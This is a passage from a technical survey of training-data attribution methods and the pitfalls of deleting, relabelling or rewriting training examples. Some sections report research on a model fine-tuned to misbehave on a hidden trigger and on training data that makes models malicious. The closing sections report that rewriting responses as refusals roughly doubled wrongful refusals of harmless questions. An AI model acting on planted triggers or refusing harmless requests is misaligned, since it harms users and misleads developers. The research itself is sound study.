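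The effects of edits can also cancel. Hu and colleagues proved that deleting two examples can change a prediction less than deleting just one of them, even when each deletion alone moves the prediction in the desired direction. This is a different problem from overshooting the minimum of a loss, because it can occur when the quantity of interest is the prediction itself.

A group's total score can also be near zero because its members have large, opposite effects. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) split random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters by their estimated effects on the model. In one group, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several of the ten digits. So a total near zero doesn't show that a group is safe to delete. If the developer deletes only part of it, the opposing effects may no longer cancel.

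### Why the top scores need not make the best set

A common way to choose an edit is to rank the training examples and delete the top *k*. In the ten-number example, deleting a 5 has a predicted loss shift of −0.32 and deleting a 0 has one of +0.08, so the top two are the 5s. But the best pair to delete is one 5 and one 0, which leaves a mean of 0.625 and a loss of about 0.0006, compared with 0.36 after deleting both 5s. The ranking misses this pair because deleting a 0 lowers the loss only after one 5 has been deleted.

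Testing every possible set would take too long. Huang and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 10⁴⁶ years for sets of 16 from 16,500 data points, at one second per test.

An adaptive greedy method deletes the example with the best score, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again, and repeats. On the ten numbers, it first deletes a 5. The prediction is then slightly too low, so it deletes a 0 next. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it found exactly the ten outliers. Hu and colleagues compared it with ranking the examples only once, on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The sets chosen by the adaptive method had larger effects on average at every set size tested.

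The adaptive method can still fail because it never reverses a deletion. If the best single deletion isn't part of the best set, the first step is wrong. This can happen when a cluster of redundant examples matters most as a group but another example has a larger effect on its own. The method also needs a new fit for every deletion, which takes little compute for a linear regression but is unrealistic for a large language model. Deleting examples in batches and rescoring between batches would be a compromise, although redundancy within a batch could still mislead the developer.

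The top of a ranked list is especially likely to contain redundant examples. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) notes that the most influential examples often form clusters. Some methods reward diversity as well as influence, but this can favour outliers.

Heo and colleagues measured how much redundancy among added examples lowers performance. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples chosen from about 270,000 and tested it on seven tasks. The average test score was 57.3 when they chose the examples with the best individual influence scores, 63.0 when they chose at random, and 66.9 when they used their correction for pairs of examples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 19.4% with the examples that had the best individual scores and 46.8% with random ones. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the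 top-scored examples came from only a few classes when the selection was small. Deleting the top-scored examples might similarly deplete a few classes, but Heo and colleagues didn't test that.

### Good rankings with large errors

Summed scores did surprisingly well in their first large test. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, deleted groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data and retrained. They used logistic regression on five datasets, including the hospital and spam data from the 2017 paper, with 1,700 groups for each. They deliberately chose groups for which the estimates should be inaccurate, such as groups of examples with similar features or with large influence on the same query.

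The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were often far off in size and usually too small. For naturally occurring groups, each made up of one crowdworker's contribution to MultiNLI, the correlation was still 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

The one exception was groups whose deletion was predicted to lower the loss on a test example, for which the estimates were not consistently too small. These are the groups that a developer would delete to fix an error. One reason, shown in the ten-number example, is that the parameter moves further than predicted but the loss can't keep falling at the same rate.

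Koh and colleagues also showed that the high correlations don't always hold. They constructed data for which the influence estimate and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs for some groups. In another construction, where they deleted only copies of single points, the estimates were always too small, but by such different factors that they ranked the groups incorrectly. The factor is large when few of the remaining examples resemble the deleted ones. Heo and colleagues later found correlations near zero for some groups of similar examples, so the 2019 results don't justify trusting summed scores for every model and every kind of group.

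### Rescaled influence functions

Koh and colleagues' more accurate approximation is called a Newton step. It divides the gradients of the deleted examples by the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples, whereas an influence function divides them by the curvature of the full training loss. In the ten-number example, the Newton step divides by eight instead of ten, which gives the correct change of −1. However, each new group needs its own curvature calculation, and the result is no longer a sum of individual scores.

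Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a cheaper version. They take the Newton step for deleting each example on its own and add up the results. For logistic regression, this only requires multiplying each example's estimated parameter change by 1/(1 − *h*), where

*h* = *p*(1 − *p*) *x*ᵀH⁻¹*x*.

Here *p* is the predicted probability, *x* is the example's list of features, and H is the Hessian of the summed training loss. The correction changes the estimate by about 1% for an example with a leverage of 0.01, doubles it at 0.5, and multiplies it by ten at 0.9.

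The benefit therefore depends on the leverages, which tend to be high when a model has many parameters for the amount of data and little regularisation. Rubinstein and Hopkins used 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each. The average leverage is at most about 0.013, so rescaling changes a typical estimate by little more than 1%, and the two methods gave similar results. When they trained on fewer reviews, the ordinary estimates became much too small, while the rescaled ones stayed close to the results of retraining. On images of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and 1,800 training images, rescaling helped when regularisation was weak but made no difference when it was strong.

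They also compared the methods on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The rescaled estimates were clearly closer to the retraining results throughout. They plot this comparison but don't give an average improvement.

Rescaling may also explain why the 2019 estimates ranked groups well. If most examples have similar leverage, the ordinary estimates are all too small by about the same factor, which largely preserves their order. On images of cats and dogs, however, ordinary influence misranked groups chosen by different methods, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

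All of these experiments used logistic regression, mostly on features from a fixed, pretrained network. They don't show that rescaling works when a developer retrains a whole neural network, where the starting point and the path of training also affect the result.

Rescaling also mostly fails to correct for redundancy, because it still adds up individual effects. In the ten-number example, it predicts a change of −0.889, closer to −1 than the original −0.8. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09 each, the true effect on a linear regression's predictions is ten times the ordinary estimate, but rescaling increases that estimate by only 10%. For linear regression, rescaling is the same as adding up the exact effects of single deletions, which is one of the two methods that failed to find Huang and colleagues' ten outliers.

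Choi and colleagues try to account for differences within a group by splitting it into two clusters and fitting a separate weight to each cluster's estimated effect. When they deleted 30% of the dog and fish images, the weighting raised the median R², a measure of how closely predicted effects match actual ones, from 0.891 to 0.945. They calculated the actual effects with the proximal Bregman response function, which keeps the new model close to the old one, so the improvement may be smaller for a developer who retrains from scratch.

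## How retrieved examples can share an artifact with the error instead of its cause

An attribution score doesn't show which part of a training example produced it. An example can rank highly for an error because it contains the mistake the model learned, or because it shares a name, a punctuation mark or a sentence length with the query. A developer who edits examples that share only the punctuation may leave the error in place and change how the model handles punctuation.

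### Why gradient similarity rewards any shared feature

*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) describes influence functions as measures of how similar the gradients of two examples are. For logistic regression, the gradient of an example is

∇L = (*p* − *y*) *x*,

where *x* is the list of features, *y* is the label (1 or 0) and *p* is the predicted probability of label 1. The difference *p* − *y* is the residual. The dot product of two gradients is the product of the residuals times the dot product of the features, so every feature that both examples contain contributes to the score.

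Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive (1) or negative (0) using two features. The content feature is 1 if the review recommends the film, −1 if it advises against it, and 0 if it gives no opinion. The artifact is the number of exclamation marks. The model wrongly classifies a review that recommends the film and has three exclamation marks as negative, and a developer wants to find the training examples that support this answer. The query is therefore (1, 3) with the label "negative".

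Two training examples also have the label "negative". Example A is (1, 0), a favourable review that somebody mislabelled. Example B is (0, 3), a plot summary with three exclamation marks, written by a critic who disliked the film. If the residuals are all equal, the ranking depends only on the dot products of the features, which are 1 for A and 9 for B. B ranks first, although A is the mislabelled example. The cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, is 0.32 for A and 0.95 for B, so B still ranks first.

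Including the curvature can correct for differences in scale. If the squared values in the training data average 1 for the content feature and 9 for exclamation marks, and the two features are unrelated, multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks B's score nine times as much as A's, which makes the scores equal. But the curvature reflects only how the features vary, so it can't show which of them is a valid reason for the label.

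B could rank first even if the model gave exclamation marks zero weight, because that weight affects the score only through the residual. So B's high score also doesn't prove that the model relies on exclamation marks.

### Contrastive queries

One way to remove a shared artifact is to score the training examples against a second query with the same artifact but different content, then subtract these scores from the original ones. Here the second query is (−1, 3), an unfavourable review with three exclamation marks.

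| Training example | Score for the query (1, 3) | Score for the counterpart (−1, 3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B (0, 3) | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A now ranks first, but the subtraction removes only what the two queries have in common. If the counterpart had two exclamation marks, B would score 9 − 6 = 3 and rank above A again.

A language model's loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the gradient combines contributions from the faulty words and everything around them. *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering* (2022) identified this problem in machine translation and proposed two remedies. One keeps only the tokens that differ between the wrong translation and the reference translation, and the other takes the difference between the gradients of two translations.

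Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, applied a similar idea to models that summarise news. They planted errors in the training data by making four name replacements in summaries, such as "England" with "China", each affecting between 0.35% and 1.17% of the data. BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, found the planted errors better than existing methods based on gradients or the model's internal representations.

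Part of the problem was that making a wrong summary less likely doesn't necessarily make the right one more likely, because the model could write many others. Ladhak and colleagues therefore scored each training example by how much it supported the model's wrong output, minus how much it supported a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also replaced the gradient products with changes in loss after a few training steps, and trained a classifier to recognise examples like the highest-ranked ones. Deleting the examples this method flagged and retraining the model cut invented names in summaries of *New York Times* articles by 70%, compared with 20% for the best alternative. They describe the contrast between the wrong and corrected outputs as critical, but this comparison tests all three changes together.

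Contrasting two outputs makes little difference for a two-class classifier, because raising the probability of one label always lowers the other's. In the film-review example, the developer has to change the input instead.

### A test with a known answer

In ordinary training data, nobody knows which examples are responsible for a behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether a search has found them. To address this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained two language models from the same starting parameters, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the sentences their filters found to have a chosen property. If only the model trained on the full corpus got a test item right, they treated the removed sentences as the source of that ability. They then measured precision at 10, the share of the search's ten highest-ranked training sentences that came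 from the removed set.

They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar (which reduces the effect of directions that many gradients share) and K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC. All three methods divided each gradient by its length. The main rankings used the score for a correct sentence minus the score for a minimally different wrong one. The table shows precision at 10 on four grammatical properties for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

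| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars") | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore") | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself") | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

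For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, the best precision was 35% for a model trained on a general corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar on facts, so a developer can't pick one method for every kind of error.

BM25, a keyword search, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns and matched the best attribution method on word order in questions, but did worse on the other tasks. It suits reflexive pronouns because the two sentences differ only in a word such as "himself". If an error involves a particular word, a keyword search may therefore find the relevant examples better than a method that needs gradients for millions of sentences.

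BM25 did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, without subtracting the score for its incorrect counterpart. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction cancels "Paris", so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. Subtracting a counterpart can therefore remove part of the content as well as an artifact. For the attribution methods, the subtraction was essential for reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", but made little difference for the other two grammatical properties or for facts.

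#### What else the searches returned

Many of the retrieved sentences that lacked the target property were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences K-FAC retrieved from Wikipedia named only one of the two entities (for the capital of France, either Paris or France alone), and only 19% named both.

About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The film reviews show the same effect. A fragment with one exclamation mark and no opinion, (0, 1), has a dot product of only 3 with the query, but its cosine is 0.95, the same as B's. Without the division, though, a few outliers with very large gradients could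 rank highly for many unrelated queries.

Sentences that name only one entity may still be relevant. They are far more common than sentences that name both, and earlier research had found that removing only the sentences with both entities did not fully stop a model from learning a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also removed sentences that name just one of the entities, except for very common names. They can't tell how much each type of sentence contributed.

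The 19% may also be higher than a full search would give. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues scored all the sentences they had removed for it, but only 5 million of the roughly 193 million others. In a search of the whole corpus, more of the other sentences could rank in the top ten.

Some of the precision figures for grammar are also uncertain because the filter for word order in questions was inaccurate. In a manual check, it found only 62% of the sentences it should have, and 62% of those it selected were correct. Some retrieved sentences counted as misses may therefore have had the right property. Each model was trained only once, so the results don't show how much the rankings would vary between training runs.

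#### Deleting "Warsaw"

Removing the sentences about facts lowered accuracy on the facts covered by Wikipedia from 20.5% to 17.3%. The net drop was small because the model lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to removing competing answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model no longer preferred Warsaw to Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

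A developer trying to fix the Prague error might therefore need to find sentences about Warsaw and Poland, which mention neither Prague nor the Czech Republic. A search for examples that resemble the question could easily miss them. Deleting them would also remove the evidence that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

### Querying a concept instead of an output

Developers often want to trace a general behaviour, such as flattery or malice, rather than one response, which also contains details unrelated to that behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual query, the loss on a response, tends to find training examples that share those details.

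An alternative method, Concept Influence, uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers can often find a direction among the activations that corresponds to a trait. Concept Influence estimates how much each training example affects the strength of the activations in that direction, rather than how much it affects the loss.

In the film-review example, a direction containing only content, (1, 0), would give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 without a counterpart query. But if the direction also captured some of the artifact, as (1, 0.5) would, B would score 1.5 and rank first. The method therefore depends on finding a direction that represents the right trait and little else.

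Kowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. They grouped the training data using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recurring features that people can often label. Ordinary influence gave its highest rankings to features concerning legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence ranked features concerning slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest.

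The top fifth of features covered about 70% of the training examples under Concept Influence and about 50% under ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this concentration in fewer, related features helps to explain why deleting data by feature worked better with Concept Influence. It means little that the top feature scored nearly 2,000 times higher under Concept Influence, because that method measures an effect on an activation and ordinary influence measures an effect on a loss.

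#### Results after retraining

The stronger evidence comes from retraining. Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, with the harmful half containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. They deleted the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B again, and had another language model rate its responses for malice from 0 to 100. The deletions substantially reduced malice in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence on all four datasets.

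Training on only the highest-ranked 10–20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset. With the insecure code, training on all the data gave a malice score near 1, while training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times higher. These examples clearly affected the behaviour, whatever features they shared with the query.

Not counting the curvature calculation, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples and ordinary influence took 1,161. Vector Filter, a much simpler method that measures only how strongly each training example activates the chosen direction, took 57 seconds. But it sometimes failed completely to find the wrong maths solutions that made the model malicious, perhaps because a wrong calculation doesn't look malicious.

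On a dataset of real conversations, however, Vector Filter did best. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised a model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and a malice score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence when more than 10% of the data was selected. It did slightly worse when the selection was very small, but that difference was within the margin of error.

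In these experiments, Kowal and colleagues chose the trait in advance. In a smaller test, they fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. They then identified internal features that had emerged only through that fine-tuning and used them as queries to find the responsible training examples. This worked without anyone specifying the trigger or the bad behaviour, but it requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

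### Earlier tools for finding artifacts

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) had already tried to identify which part of a training example mattered. Their method finds influential training examples, then highlights the words in them that contribute most to their influence.

Researchers tested a method for detecting artifacts on film reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "8/10". A model that should judge the text can use the rating as a shortcut. One version of the method placed a rating among its top five words for 99% of the test reviews. Highlighting words in the test review alone did so for at most 78%. Finding influential examples and treating all their words as equally important never placed a rating in the top five.

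Highlighting words in the retrieved training examples can also reveal patterns that highlighting the query can't. HANS tests whether a model relies on words shared between two sentences. In each test, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting words in the query doesn't make the overlap stand out. In ordinary training examples only some words are shared, so a reader can see the pattern if the highlighted words are mostly the shared ones.

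In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) used influence scores to train a model not to rely on a known artifact. They built a dataset for telling short texts from long ones. In the training data, 90% of the short texts began with "Negative." and 90% of the long ones with "Positive.", while in the test data these words were unrelated to length. For a typical long text beginning with "Positive.", other long texts beginning with "Positive." had influence scores 0.15 higher on average than long texts beginning with "Negative.", on a scale from −1 to 1.

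Influence tuning alternates ordinary training with steps that reduce this gap. Those steps minimise a separate loss:

(average influence of examples with the same artifact − average influence of examples with a different artifact)²,

where all the examples have the same label as the query. It raised test accuracy from 76.0% to 80.5%. A simpler version that compared the model's internal representations reached 82.2%, and training on data without the extra words gave 85.0%. On a second dataset, where the task was to recognise a grammatical form, influence tuning raised accuracy from 75.3% to 88.2%.

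The method leaves the training data unchanged, so it avoids deleting useful examples. But someone has to know what the artifact is and mark the examples that contain it. When only 5% of the examples were marked, test accuracy on the text-length task was 78.2%, excluding failed training runs.

### Cause, by-product or indirect evidence

When the retrieved examples share an artifact with the query, the artifact may be the cause of the error. If so, changing it in the query should change the model's answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this by altering the ratings in film reviews. Replacing each rating with one from the opposite end of the scale changed the model's answer for 38% of the reviews, and removing the rating changed it for 9%. The search had found a real shortcut. The retrieved examples could still all be correctly labelled, because the fault lies in how often ratings and labels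 occur together across the dataset, not in any single example.

In another test, a model for detecting offensive tweets relied on words and symbols that aren't offensive in themselves. Hiding the word "white" changed the model's answer for 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, and hiding an exclamation mark did so for 7.6%. Hiding a random word changed 1.8% of answers on average.

The shared artifact may instead be a by-product of the search. Some of the fragments naming a city and a date are probably by-products, because dividing by the length of the gradient favours short texts. If a group of retrieved examples is a by-product, retraining without it should change the loss on the query no more than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen examples (a matched random control). Someone who supplies data can also manipulate attribution scores, as *On the Fragility of Data Attribution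 When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed for models trained jointly by several organisations.

Examples that look like by-products can also be real but indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* examined which training sentences most influenced models on 15 grammar rules. For 14 of the rules, less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences directly showed the rule; for the other, 34% did. Deleting the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't directly show the rule, about 2.5% of the corpus, lowered accuracy by 3 to 44 percentage points more than deleting a matched random group, with a median of about 12 points.

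Deleting the same number of sentences chosen by BM25 did less damage. For the five rules with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 direct examples also did less damage, perhaps because many remained. The indirect evidence shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than the random group did, but it met some or all of the rule's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate. A keyword search would miss most of this similarity.

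The effects were also fairly specific. Deleting the indirect evidence for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points and on other rules by a median of 0.3. The models had only about 67 million parameters, but the experiment shows that a developer shouldn't dismiss an influential example just because it doesn't contain the behaviour in question.

### Why reading the examples may not settle it

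Developers usually inspect the retrieved examples before editing them. This works well when the fault is visible, such as a wrong label, but is less reliable when content and artifact occur together. Suppose the film-review data also contain example C, with features (1, 3) and the label "negative". Its dot product with the query is 10, the highest of the three. A developer would see a mislabelled favourable review and might assume that its content explains its rank, but 9 of the 10 points come from the exclamation marks.

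Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested how well people find artifacts by planting some in film reviews, for example by adding common, neutral adjectives to positive training reviews but not to negative ones. They showed nine graduate students examples the model had misclassified, with one of three kinds of explanation, and let them try their own inputs on the model. When the students saw only influential training reviews, their average accuracy in identifying the artifacts was 3.7%, and most gave up early. Average accuracy was 31.6% when they saw important words highlighted in the misclassified review and 47.0% when the highlighted words were in the training reviews.

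Nine students are too few for precise estimates, but they had worked with similar models before and were still wrong about half the time with even the best method. Kowal and colleagues also warn that people who inspect top-ranked examples can miss patterns, disagree with one another, or see what they expect to see. A developer who already suspects a cause can probably find some support for it in a list of ten examples.

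Sometimes researchers can confirm that examples matter but can't explain why. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used influence estimates to select fine-tuning examples that made language models behave worse or better. Retraining confirmed the predicted effects, but the researchers found no convincing explanation of what distinguished the selected examples. Influence was somewhat correlated with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, yet selecting examples by those two qualities worked less well in retraining than selecting by influence.

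## How relabelled, rewritten and added examples create new errors

Unlike deletion, relabelling, rewriting and adding examples put new information into the training data, and that information always includes more than the intended correction. A corrected answer about tax law, for example, has the right content, but it also has a topic, a length, a tone and perhaps a stock opening sentence. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce all of these, although the developer wanted only the correct content.

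### Ten corrected questions with one phrase in common

Suppose a chatbot uses logistic regression to decide whether to decline a question. The model has one feature for whether the question rests on a false premise, another for whether it contains "in what year", and a constant that sets how often the model declines in general. Both features start with zero weight, so the model declines every question with probability 0.12.

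A developer finds ten questions with false premises that the chatbot tried to answer, such as "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", and fine-tunes the model to decline them. All ten contain the phrase "in what year", so the model may learn to decline valid questions that contain it too.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the residual times the feature. Both features equal 1 in all ten questions, so the two weights and the constant rise by the same amount. To raise the probability of declining from 0.12 to 0.90, their sum has to rise from −2.0 to 2.2, so each rises by 1.4. The table shows the probability of declining different kinds of question.

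| Question | Before | After training on the ten questions | After also adding ten counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise, with the phrase | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False premise, without the phrase | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Sound premise, with the phrase | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Sound premise, without the phrase | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The model now declines the ten questions, but it also declines most sound questions that contain the phrase and about a third of those that don't. A developer who retested only the ten would find them all fixed and miss the new errors.

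For the last column, the developer also trains the model to answer ten sound questions that contain the phrase. These examples push the phrase's weight and the constant back down, while the weight for false premises keeps rising. But ten examples for a language model share many more features than one phrase, and nobody can write counterparts for every shared feature.

### Relabelling with a wrong suggestion

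Changing a label is a stronger edit than deleting the example, and the difference is largest when the original label was right. Suppose a logistic regression gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.95. The residual is 0.05 in size, so deleting the example changes the gradient by 0.05*x*, where *x* is the example's list of features. Switching the label changes the gradient by *x*, 20 times as much.

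If the model gives a wrong label a probability of only 0.05, deleting the example changes the gradient by 0.95*x* and relabelling it changes the gradient by *x*, so relabelling gains very little over deletion. Relabelling has a clear advantage only when the model has memorised the wrong label.

With more than two classes, the developer also needs a way to choose the new label. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, use a few trusted examples whose labels an expert has verified. Their method, DUTI, looks for the smallest set of label changes after which a retrained model would classify the trusted examples correctly. It minimises

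average loss on the trusted examples + average loss on the training examples with their new labels + γ × average probability moved away from the original labels,

where the model is always the one that training on the new labels would produce. Each new label is a set of probabilities over the classes, so it can change gradually. A large γ permits few changes. DUTI starts with a large value and keeps halving it until it has flagged more examples than a person is willing to check.

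Zhang and colleagues tested DUTI on 400 images of handwritten digits, 133 of which had wrong labels that a network had produced from blurred copies. With 160 trusted images, DUTI suggested the right label for more than half of the 133 in fewer than 200 attempts. But it also suggested replacing the wrong label 8 on an image of a 4 with another wrong label, 7. Influence functions, used to choose the label with the best predicted effect on the trusted images, made the same kind of mistake. They suggested a 5 for an image of a 3 and a 0 for an image of an 8.

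A model can also misclassify a trusted example when every training label is right. Zhang and colleagues describe three such cases:

- The model is too simple for the true pattern, such as a straight boundary where the real one is curved.
- The trusted example lies in a region that the training data barely cover.
- The labels are naturally noisy and the model is flexible enough to fit the noise.

In each case DUTI flags correct labels as errors. The hospital data from the 2017 paper illustrate the second case. If the misclassified child were a trusted example, DUTI might well suggest relabelling the three readmitted children. An automatic pipeline would apply that change, though an expert with access to the hospital's records would reject it.

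#### Letting influential examples vote

In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) used a vote instead of an expert to relabel examples. They trained a model on part of the data. For each example in another part, they found the training examples with the most helpful influence on it and gave it the label that won a vote among them. The model could then be fine-tuned on the relabelled part. The tasks were subjective, such as recognising hate speech, sarcasm and irony.

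On one hate-speech dataset, fine-tuning a BERT model on examples relabelled by vote raised its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0.622 to 0.653. Fine-tuning on the same examples with their original labels raised it to 0.637, so about half of the gain came from the extra round of training. The vote changed about 5% of the labels. When Banerjee and colleagues instead changed about 5% at random, the score fell to 0.543.

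Some of the votes went wrong for the reasons described in the previous section. One post thanked somebody for being entertaining at a signing and mentioned catching a flight, and the examples that influenced it merely contained the words "entertainment" or "flight". Votes can also spread wrong labels. If an influential post is labelled "hate speech" when it should be "offensive", the examples it votes on can get the same wrong label.

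On subjective tasks, it isn't always clear what counts as a correction. One change that Banerjee and colleagues present as a success relabelled a post calling for Nazis to lose their jobs from "normal" to "offensive". A reasonable annotator could have disagreed with the new label, but relabelling by vote overwrites that judgement.

In a more cautious version, people rechecked only the machine-labelled examples that had a harmful influence on validation data. They relabelled between 7 and 21 examples per dataset, and accuracy rose by 0 to 4 points. The test sets had 500 posts, so even the largest gain is about 20 posts. Still, this version required very little work, and a person approved every change.

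### Rewriting responses

Luo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rewriting and reweighting. They used four language models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and tried to change how often the models abstained, meaning they declined to answer a question with no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their predicted effect on abstention and selected the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600, each 2.5% of the data.

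They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with either refusals or statements agreeing to help. For each edit, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, and they included matched random controls.

Deletion and doubling had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights or editing 1.25% or 5% of the data didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting had much stronger effects and worked in both directions, and rewriting more examples generally moved the models further. In OLMo2-7B, the largest model, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 46.9% to 63.3% when the bottom-ranked examples were rewritten as refusals, but only to 50.2% when random examples were rewritten.

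Replacing an example's response with a refusal can change the gradient much more than removing or doubling the example. A fine-tuned model already gives the original response a fairly high probability, so that response adds little to the gradient, while a refusal is unlikely at first and adds a lot. Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with the new responses, keeping the model and its curvature fixed, and found that the bottom-ranked examples changed from discouraging abstention to encouraging it.

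This also means the original score can't predict the effect of the rewrite, because it describes the old response. In this method, influence only helps choose which examples to edit.

#### Side effects on abstention

Luo and colleagues describe the side effects on abstention as minor. The gains were mostly on the two kinds of question they had used as queries, those with unknown answers and those with false premises. Results changed less on questions that were subjective or lacked context. In OLMo2-7B, the share of correct decisions about whether to abstain went from 70.1% to 70.0%.

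However, the edit introduced new errors even though accuracy stayed stable. If a model correctly declines more questions but makes the same number of correct decisions overall, it must also wrongly decline more, by about the same number. Precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, fell from 0.770 to 0.677 in OLMo2-7B and by as much as 0.11 in another model. Together with the rise in abstention, this means that for every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, OLMo2-7B correctly declined about 63 instead of 47, but also wrongly declined about 30 answerable questions instead of 14.

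That may be a good trade if invented answers are dangerous, but wrongful refusals roughly doubled.

The loss in mathematics was smaller. Changing the selected examples to refusals lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 38.7% to 36.2%. Changing random examples instead lowered it to 35.5%, so the loss seems to come from inserting refusals rather than from which examples were changed.

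Luo and colleagues drew the refusals from 80 templates so that the models wouldn't depend on a single phrase. This removes the kind of shared wording in the ten-question example. But every template had to fit any question, so the refusals were all still generic, and a model could learn to give generic refusals more often.

#### Over-refusal in the safety test

They repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests, using only OLMo2-7B. The table shows some of the results. "Top" means the 1,600 examples whose original responses should most strengthen refusal, and "bottom" means the 1,600 that should most weaken it.

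| Edit | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.644 | 0.516 |
| Top rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.764 | 0.252 |
| Bottom rewritten as refusals | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.368 |
| Random examples rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.684 | 0.504 |
| Top rewritten as agreement | 0.334 | 0.288 | 0.252 |
| Top counted twice | 0.779 | 0.604 | 0.536 |
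| Bottom deleted | 0.784 | 0.664 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the top examples as refusals raised the score on harmful prompts from 0.792 to 0.880. It also lowered the score on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting randomly chosen examples changed both scores very little, so choosing influential examples increased both the benefit and the side effect. Doubling the top examples or deleting the bottom ones slightly lowered the score on harmful prompts, though both should have raised it.

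The lower XSTest score may not mean that the model refused more harmless requests. The score also fell to 0.252 when the top examples became statements of agreement, and a model that agrees more often shouldn't refuse more harmless requests. XSTest includes some unsafe prompts too, which may explain the drop if the score covers both kinds.

The scores on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are separate evidence of over-refusal. They rose when the new responses refused and fell when the new responses agreed, as a refusal rate would. Luo and colleagues state that a higher score always means a safer model, so this score appears to count refusing a harmless prompt as safe. If so, a developer who averaged all the benchmarks into one safety score would count some of the over-refusal as an improvement.

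Safety suffered more than abstention, and Luo and colleagues suggest this was because their safety queries were too broad. They combined 300 harmful prompts from three collections, while the abstention queries came mainly from two specific kinds of question. Varied harmful prompts may have little in common except that the model should refuse them.

Another possible reason is that the edit replaced the response in every selected example with a refusal, even if the prompt was harmless. This directly trained the model to refuse any harmless prompts the ranking had picked. Checking each prompt first would avoid this, but the experiment didn't include that check.

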